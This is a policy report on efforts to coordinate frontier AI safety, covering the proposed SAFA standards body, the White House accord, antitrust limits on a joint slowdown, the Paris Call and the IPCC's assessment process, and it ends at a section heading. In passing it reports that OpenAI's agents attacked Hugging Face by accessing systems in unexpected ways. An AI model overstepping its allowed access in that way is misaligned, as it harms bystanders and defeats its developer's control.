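By 2026 people inside the companies were asking for more than shared tests. In July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Two companies also endorsed it, which they could do without changing their plans because it did not call for any company to slow down immediately. Its signatories wanted governments and developers to be able to slow down if they later decided to, which would require, among other things, agreeing on how to measure progress and check what rivals are doing.

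OpenAI has since suggested that the industry could use the perplexity of base models to help pace itself, and has shared how the perplexity of its own had changed over time, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a product. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure is simple and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after the base model is trained, so a company could keep its perplexity steady while its products became far more capable.

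Anthropic and OpenAI have also made some progress on checking, though each acted independently. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and according to thezvi, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

The most ambitious plan for a joint institution is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed its forerunner, a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good technical staff and pay for computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

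The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Although FINRA is private, federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and carry on trading. FINRA can fine firms, expel them and bar individuals from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

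SAFA would copy FINRA without the statute and supervising agency behind it, which are the more important half of the model. The companies wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The plan that emerged in late September does not explain how SAFA would enforce its standards. Without a law, a member that failed an inspection could resign, and the remaining members could threaten it with little except bad publicity.

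The most detailed account of SAFA's proposed work comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary in Chinese of The Information's reporting. SAFA would:

- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
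- accredit independent auditors.

It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. If it only wrote standards, it could be a small office, but it would have to rely on test results from the companies or from auditors they pay. Running its own laboratory would let it check those results, but it would need scarce engineers and a great deal of computing power, and most of its funding would still come from the companies whose models it tests.

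A laboratory would also overlap with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within the Department of Commerce. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its tests with others, but they had not settled how to divide the work. One sensible split would leave CAISI the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as those for nuclear weapons, and give SAFA the more routine ones. Giving CAISI more money instead would avoid having an industry body check its own funders, but it would depend on Congress.

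The companies don't appear to have launched SAFA or named anyone to run it by early December. Reports in September disagreed about the candidates. ETV Bharat reported that the companies were approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive, and contacting Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, about a leading role. 李 lists both among several names under discussion, along with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but adds that the group had not formally contacted everyone on the list. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers.

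One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help, because companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to respond to public worry. SAFA's proposed work overlaps with that of the Forum, which already publishes guidance on testing and outside assessment. SAFA could add an obligation to follow the guidance, but this is the least detailed part of its plan.

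### The White House accord

While the three companies were planning SAFA, the White House obtained a looser commitment from a larger group. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists its four promises. Each company will introduce controls to monitor what its AI can do, form an internal team to do this, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to supervise the team.

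Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, which may be why Meta and Nvidia were willing to sign. According to 李, public opposition from the heads of those two companies had helped stall the earlier plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. The accord also fits Zuckerberg's view that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The signatories made no commitments to one another about how fast they would develop AI.

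Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which would be around the beginning of February 2027.

Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines for the promises. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form teams, hire auditors and announce how they would put internal controls in place. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted by CNA. That fairly describes what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face. Minimum standards for the controls are to follow in January.

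These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask Meta on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors by then, and have set no date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* does name cybersecurity and biosecurity as two of those areas, though.

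It is also odd that the companies must hire auditors before anyone has agreed what an AI safety auditor should examine or who is competent to do it. At the meeting, the companies stressed that the industry needs auditing standards, and SAFA was supposed to accredit auditors. Until SAFA or something like it exists, each company will choose and pay its auditor and largely decide what the auditor examines. Similarly, US accountants mostly regulated their own auditing of public companies until 2002, when Congress responded to the collapse of the energy company Enron by creating a board to inspect them.

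The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which gives the Forum a more official role than before. The choice suggests that SAFA was not ready to take the job, but the Forum may simply have been more convenient, since the accord covers companies outside SAFA.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

If two developers share a test that shows whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, each still decides for itself what to release and when. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score before June, customers lose the chance to buy a better model in March from whichever company would have finished first, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other. A cartel with no interest in safety would want the same agreement, so courts might treat it as a restriction of output even though it does not fix a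 price.

A good motive may not protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would be making a very similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes AI unsafe.

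The companies would have a better case if they could show that their agreement improved competition, for instance by giving customers products they could trust. Courts applying the rule of reason count such benefits. But many of the worst AI accidents would harm bystanders, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and a benefit to bystanders is not obviously a benefit to competition. Competition law therefore has the most difficulty taking into account the strongest safety argument for slowing down, which is that it would help prevent these accidents.

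Experts disagree about how serious this difficulty is. One of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that regulators could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. Others thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Almost none of them wanted Congress to pass an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the contributors, but their wariness is notable because the Chamber usually wants lighter regulation.

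A decision that a company makes alone is legally much safer. When Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, he was announcing one company's policy. Courts don't infer an agreement merely because competitors behave alike, so Anthropic could lawfully reach the same decision for its own reasons. Each company would still risk the other changing its mind, and the purpose of a binding agreement would be to remove that risk.

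This helps explain why Amodei wanted a waiver and OpenAI's Chris Lehane did not. Lehane was talking about conversations on safety, which The Indian Express reports the three companies had been holding for several weeks. Amodei wanted rivals to coordinate a slowdown in development, which he thought was urgent because AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Both men could be right about the law, since they were describing different activities. Amodei made this difference less clear by asking for a waiver to cover "conversations", because a slowdown would need permission for any resulting agreement.

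Ferguson, who stressed that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, objected to companies requesting both new regulations and permission to coordinate. New regulations are expensive to follow, which makes it harder for small companies to enter a market. If the established companies may also coordinate, they are protected from competition with newcomers and with each other. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

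This suspicion is reasonable and has precedent. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential US safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from competition law. SAFA would give its founders a similar opportunity if they wrote the benchmarks for deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

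Ferguson questions the companies' motives, but that does not settle whether a race is making AI unsafe. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August he had praised competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new releases almost every week. Amodei sees those releases as part of the danger. If Amodei is right, an official whose job is to protect competition is poorly suited to fix the problem, and Congress would have to decide how much competition to give up.

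Government supervision would reduce both the legal risk and the suspicion. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that FINRA's predecessor and its members were immune from certain antitrust claims because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise the conduct in question. SAFA could not rely on that reasoning without a government overseer. The companies also could not assume that the White House's encouragement protects them. In 1940 the Court held that government officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give the oil companies involved immunity.

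SAFA might still qualify for a more modest protection. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation faces limited damages in antitrust cases if it notifies the government of its work and follows open and balanced procedures that include a right of appeal. Three companies writing rules for everyone else would struggle to meet these conditions, so they would have a legal reason to let others take part. The law does not protect the companies that participate in the organisation.

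The companies could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route. It is quicker than legislation and would require the companies to write down exactly what they want to do. But the letter would not bind the courts or private plaintiffs, and a competitor that successfully sued over a joint slowdown could collect three times its losses.

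## Who is included and who is left out

If a competitor sued over a joint slowdown, it would probably be one that had no say in the agreement. Developers left out of writing a standard may also ignore it, or suspect that their rivals designed it to hurt them.

The table below covers four research papers, two industry bodies and the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed in November 2026. P means people took part personally, and O means the organisation itself did. A dash means no known participant, and "n/a" means the organisation did not exist yet.

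| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Mistral | Cohere | Chinese developers | Government institutes | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems (2016) | P | n/a | P | – | – | – | n/a | n/a | n/a | – | n/a | P |
| Chain-of-thought paper (2025) | P | P | P | P | – | P | – | – | – | – | P | P |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | P | P | P | P | P | – | P | – | – | – | P | P |
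| Intelligence-explosion paper (2026) | P | P | – | – | P | – | – | – | – | – | – | P |
| Frontier Model Forum | O | O | O | O | O | O | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SAFA as planned | O | O | O | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Paris Call (2026) | O | O | – | – | O | – | – | O | O | – | O | O |

The Google DeepMind column covers all of Google, including Google Brain, where three of the 2016 authors worked. "Independent" means outside both the AI companies and government. The Singapore row counts people who attended the conference as well as those who signed the paper. In the Paris row, governments signed rather than their AI institutes, and the independent signatories were organisations.

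A single P in the table can stand for one person or several. The chain-of-thought paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, of whom 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. Six more worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two at Magic and Scale AI, smaller companies that have no column in the table.

People with two affiliations count under both, but only if the paper lists both. The chain-of-thought paper lists two each for Yoshua Bengio (the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila) and Owain Evans (the non-profit Truthful AI and UC Berkeley). All four institutions are independent, so this doesn't change the table. A stricter rule that also counted unlisted roles would put a P under xAI, because Dan Hendrycks, who signed for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has also advised xAI.

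The dashes in the intelligence-explosion row are the least certain. GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues lists 12 authors without their employers and shortens the rest to "et al.", so the paper may have an author from Google or Meta.

### The same companies and often the same people

OpenAI appears in every row, Anthropic in every row since its founding in 2021, and Google in five of the seven. These companies recur partly because their researchers know one another. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic. Another, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and endorsed the chain-of-thought paper while at a third company, Thinking Machines. Paul Christiano, the possible adviser to SAFA, co-wrote the 2016 paper while at Berkeley and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according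 to 李.

Researchers at rival companies who used to work together can call each other, which makes joint papers easier to write. Their shared history also makes the papers weaker evidence of independent agreement. When people from three companies sign the same warning, some of them may have formed their views together as colleagues.

The chain-of-thought paper has two first authors from outside the competing developers, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supplied one senior author each. This may have made it easier for competitors to take part, because none was joining a rival's project.

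Three developers in the table appear only where a government issued the invitations. xAI staff attended the Singapore government's conference, and Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris Call. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also signed the White House accord in September 2026. A government's guest list may be wider than a company's, but it is not necessarily neutral, because governments have their own reasons for choosing guests. France naturally wants Mistral, its leading AI developer, at a meeting in Paris. Canada had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before both signed the declaration, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

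Only one row, the Singapore Consensus, includes both American and Chinese participants. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rather than from the companies that sell China's best-known models. The two groups were also discussing what to study, which requires little of either country. Both governments signed a general declaration at Bletchley in 2023. But at France's AI summit in February 2025, China backed the final statement and the United States declined, as DW (2025) reported.

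### Why the others are missing

Few absences have a published explanation, so a dash does not necessarily mean a refusal. The clearest cases involve governments. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the February 2025 statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined for very different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain wanted a more demanding text, at least on security. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States seems to have wanted a less demanding text. It reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation".

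Companies have also occasionally explained their decisions. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law behind it. That explanation was about the code, and it does not show why Meta made other decisions it has not explained.

Entry criteria explain some of the dashes in the industry rows. When its founders announced the Frontier Model Forum, they limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and will contribute to joint work. These criteria rule out universities and government institutes. They could also rule out a small developer, but no rejected applicant is publicly known, so xAI, Mistral and Cohere may never have applied.

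SAFA's criteria are still unsettled. Meta would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, which would spare it some work, but this is separate from whether it could join SAFA and help write the standards. The working group had not decided who could be a member. A company could start with no duties and no vote, and its next model could then cross a threshold set by its competitors.

Geopolitics probably explains much of the exclusion of Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to Chinese-owned companies on national security grounds, and it would be strange for Anthropic to send the same companies confidential warnings about weaknesses in its models. The Greek technology outlet Infocom reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he thinks this would let China get ahead. Still, neither the Forum nor the planners of SAFA appear to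 have said publicly that they exclude Chinese developers for geopolitical reasons.

The reasons for developers' absence from the research papers are mostly unknown. Korbak and colleagues list nobody from Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere or a Chinese developer, and do not explain how they chose whom to ask. A dash for these companies could mean that their researchers were not invited, were told by their employers not to sign, or disagreed with the paper.

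### What the Paris Call contains and who signed it

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026 with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. It followed talks at a G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

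The declaration cites an earlier set of company commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed those commitments, including Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of these five signed in Paris. Their Seoul signatures are useful evidence about why, because they show that all five have been willing to sign a safety text written with governments.

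Even the list of Paris signatories is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names:

- six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

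A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI and all the civil society organisations. The nine governments it lists are exactly those whose leaders attended the meeting, so the Dutch foreign ministry may have copied an attendance list. The three added governments may instead have signed late, since the declaration stayed open and Canada said it was updating its list. Global News also counts Japan among the first to endorse the declaration. The six governments that appear on both lists can safely be counted as signatories.

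The signatories made three broad commitments. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. All three groups will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

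Some of this would be valuable, such as a standard format for safety results, because different developers' figures have little in common. The shutdown commitment also covers models that a company is still training or using internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is one of the signatories.

But the text leaves signatories many ways to avoid changing what they do. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that thinks its present arrangements are good enough could keep them as they are. On incidents, the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word.

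Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The Seoul commitments were more specific on limits because each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, although each could set its own limits.

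No reason has emerged for the most conspicuous absences. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when the declaration appeared. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the United States had a chance to sign but, at least initially, did not. Published accounts name no Chinese official among the attendees and don't establish whether Macron invited one. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, no official representative of the European Union attended either, which is odd because the EU writes the AI rules that bind France, Finland and the Netherlands.

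Meta's absence fits Mark Zuckerberg's view that companies can look after the safety of their own products. Google's absence is harder to explain, because Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, had supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together, and Google was planning SAFA with two companies that signed.

### Whether it matters who writes the rules

According to Infocom, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argued in a September post that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. This could happen even if the leaders acted in good faith. Suppose, hypothetically, that required tests cost $5 million for each new model. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 5 per cent for one with $100 million. People at the larger company might sincerely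 think the tests are cheap.

李 reports a fear among developers of open-weight models that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and make it especially hard for them to help set standards. These developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and modify it. Users can then remove its safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which suppresses the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

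What a safety threshold measures can favor closed developers over open ones. If an open model and a closed one are equally capable of helping someone make a pathogen, both may pass when evaluators test them with their safeguards in place. If evaluators instead test what a determined user could do, the open model may fail because anyone can remove its safeguards, while the closed one passes because its developer can monitor for misuse and block accounts. A standards body run by companies that mostly sell closed models would benefit from the second method, but that method may also be the right one, because the difference in risk is real. Open developers should have a say in how evaluators measure that difference, though they also have an interest in the result.

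The case for a small group is that very few companies build the most capable models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of them, so a standard that these three follow would cover much of the danger when a new ability first appears. An agreement among three companies also needs approval from fewer lawyers than one among thirty, and the three can show each other sensitive results they would never show to a room of 50 people.

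The record on speed is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results within three months. But the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its founding to reach an information-sharing agreement, and SAFA had apparently not launched about five months after Hassabis proposed its forerunner. Macron got a much larger and more varied group to sign a declaration, the Paris Call, less than five months after the meeting in Évian. The most likely explanation is that speed depends more on how much the participants promise than on how many there are. The Paris Call was quick partly because it postponed the hard decisions.

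The claim about coverage also weakens over time. Open models have usually matched the abilities of leading closed models after a delay. Once they do, a standard that covers only the leading developers misses many of the models that have a dangerous ability. A small group could reasonably start the work, but it would need to bring in other developers before their models reached the same level.

Both sides can find support in the Paris Call. It has the wider membership that Gomez might want, including his own company, which suggests that he objects less to safety rules than to his largest competitors writing them. Its terms for open models are also mild. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They promise shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control", and a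 model is no longer within its developer's control once it is published. Mistral and Hugging Face could comfortably sign these terms. Nobody has published an account of the drafting, so their influence on these passages is a guess, but three sellers of closed models might well have written a different text.

Wide membership did not bring in the companies and governments whose absence does the most damage. Without Google, the shared repository might hold comparable results for Claude and GPT models but not for Gemini. Google could still publish in the same format without signing, and warnings about threats can reach Google, Meta and Amazon through the Frontier Model Forum. Those arrangements don't help with Chinese models, whose developers belong to neither group.

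The American government's absence may matter more than Google's. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The United States, which has not signed, has the most power over how OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft train models and use them internally. France can regulate the products these companies sell there, but it can't easily inspect a training run in Texas. The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit also doubted the commitments' effectiveness without the two countries that lead in AI.

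Congress could close part of this gap. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI reportedly supports, would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, according to Infocom. The law would apply to Google and Meta whether or not they were invited to Paris, and Cohere could publicly lobby over its terms. It would not cover a Chinese developer that trained its models in China and stayed out of the American market.

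## How the IPCC produces an assessment

The Paris Call's signatories promised to publish safety results in a shared repository, but someone would still have to work out what those results show. The IPCC does that job for climate research, and most proposals for an AI counterpart borrow part of its procedure. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the first volume of its sixth assessment, is a good example to follow from start to finish because the panel published so much about how its authors wrote it.

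### Choosing the questions and the authors

The IPCC's 195 member governments elect a bureau, the group of scientists who run the panel for one cycle. Three working groups divide the subject into physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. The IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013) require a meeting of experts to draft an outline before each report. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. They choose the chapter topics but don't write the chapters, and they can hold up a report by failing to agree on its due date.

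Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. For the 2021 report, they had six weeks in autumn 2017 to submit names, and the bureau chose from their lists the following January. The bureau may also add experts it knows from their publications, so a government can't exclude a scientist by leaving her off its list. Under the rules, the authors should represent a range of scientific views, include both newcomers and veterans, and normally include at least two people from developing countries.

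The IPCC counts 234 authors from 64 countries on the report. Of these, 198 wrote the text and 36 were review editors, who check that the authors take reviewers' comments seriously and may not write the text they oversee. The IPCC paid none of the 234 a salary. About 41 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63 per cent were new to the process.

### Drafts and 78,007 comments

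The authors work from published research, most of it peer-reviewed, and must describe competing views where each has significant scientific support. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 different works in the 2021 report's reference lists. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the same data found that only about 11 of them were in a language other than English, although the authors also read works they did not cite.

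Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise it, and experts and governments then comment on the second draft for at least another eight. Governments comment again on the Summary for Policymakers before they meet to approve it. The 2021 report received 23,462 comments on its first draft, 51,387 on its second and 3,158 in the last government round, a total of 78,007, or nearly 400 for each person who wrote it. The comment counts come from an infographic that Corinne Beurtey made for the IPCC.

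The authors answer the comments in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is finished. Few scientific journals are this open. A critic who suspects that the authors dismissed a good objection can look up their reply.

### Approving the Summary line by line

Governments "accept" the full report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each sentence. They "approve" the Summary line by line. The 2021 Summary condensed a report of 2,500 pages into about 30, so deciding what to include mattered almost as much as deciding how to word it.

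In an approval session, delegates propose changes to a sentence shown on a screen, and the authors tell them whether the chapters support the new wording. By convention, the authors can refuse wording that the evidence does not support. The written rule is weaker and provides only that the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapters, "should be consulted" to keep the Summary consistent with the report.

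But the authors can't make governments keep a sentence. In 2014 delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the mitigation Summary, though the material stayed in the full report. A government that dislikes a finding is therefore much more likely to get it left out than to get something false put in.

Scientists put up with this because, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, all governments recognise the findings as a factual basis after approval. A negotiator who attacks a finding at the next climate conference may have to explain why his own delegation approved it.

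### How the authors express uncertainty

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, and before 2010 the IPCC's own working groups used them differently. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave all three groups a common vocabulary. It has two scales. The likelihood scale is for findings with a probability that the authors can estimate:

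| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely outcome is also likely. Authors should use the most informative term, or give the probability itself if they can. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because the phrase means a probability of around a half.

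Confidence, the second scale, runs from very low to very high and does not express a probability. It depends on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust), judged by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and on how far the evidence agrees (low, medium or high). If ten studies reach the same answer because they all use the same small dataset, agreement is high but evidence is limited. No formula combines the two judgements, but confidence should rise with each. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should describe both without giving a level of confidence.

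Authors must also provide a "traceable account" in the chapter of how they reached each judgement. The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the qualifiers. In 2013 the IPCC called it "extremely likely" (at least 95 per cent) that humans had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2021 it stated as fact that humans had warmed the planet.

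### One range from several kinds of evidence

*The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) defines climate sensitivity as the equilibrium warming expected from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a committee of American scientists put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2013 report still gave that as the likely range, after more than three decades of research. The 2021 report narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

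Part of the evidence comes from the physics of the atmosphere. According to the 2021 report, doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.93 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet warms until it sends that energy back to space, and each degree of warming sends back about 1.16 watts per square metre. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. The second number is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how clouds will change. Its very likely range is 0.51 to 1.81, which would put sensitivity anywhere from about 2.2 to 7.7°C. The upper end is so high because dividing by a small number gives a large result.

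Measured warming since the nineteenth century is strong evidence against low values. If sensitivity were only 1°C, the greenhouse gases emitted so far could hardly have warmed the planet as much as they have. Measured warming is weaker evidence against high values, because air pollution has cooled the planet by an uncertain amount and hidden some of the warming. Ancient climates are more useful for excluding high values. Carbon dioxide was much lower in the last ice age, so if sensitivity were 7°C, the world should have been far colder than ice cores and sediments suggest. A fourth kind of evidence came from giving more weight to climate models that correctly reproduce something scientists can observe, such as present-day clouds.

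An invented example shows why the combined range can be narrower than the range from any one kind of evidence. Suppose that, with no prior reason to favour any value, physics alone gives a 10 per cent chance that sensitivity is below 2°C, 60 per cent that it is between 2 and 5°C, and 30 per cent that it is higher. The historical record alone gives 20, 70 and 10 per cent. If the two are independent, we can multiply the figures for each band and rescale them to add up to 100. The middle band then gets about 89 per cent, up from 60 and 70, though this is too confident if the two sources share a hidden error.

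Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) did a much more careful calculation of this kind in "An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence", and got a central range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. The IPCC also used judgement, and its likely range is slightly wider. The IPCC notes beside its chart of the estimates that it did not directly use the sensitivities of the newest climate models as evidence. Some of those models gave more than 5°C.

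The approved Summary gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. The report's first chapter gave the same temperatures without those confidence levels, and an IPCC correction list replaces that passage with the Summary's wording. Changing chapters after politicians have approved a summary is less alarming than it sounds, because the rules allow only changes needed for consistency and the authors must list them in writing. In this case, the change added information about the uncertainty.

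### What the assessments achieved

IPCC reports have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, and international courts have cited them, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). The first report came out in 1990, two years before the UN's climate convention. The fifth, published in 2013 and 2014, helped shape the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

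The clearest case of the IPCC influencing policy is its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested. The report concluded that limiting warming to that level would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Many countries have since adopted that date for their own targets, most likely because of the report.

IPCC authors have also been useful in the negotiations. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the first ended in 2023. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC timetable that IPCC authors took part in the stocktake's workshops and challenged countries' arguments.

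The IPCC can influence a treaty's text, but emissions have still risen for most of its existence. Governments can also approve a report and later decline to support it. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the 1.5°C report, two months after governments had approved its Summary.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

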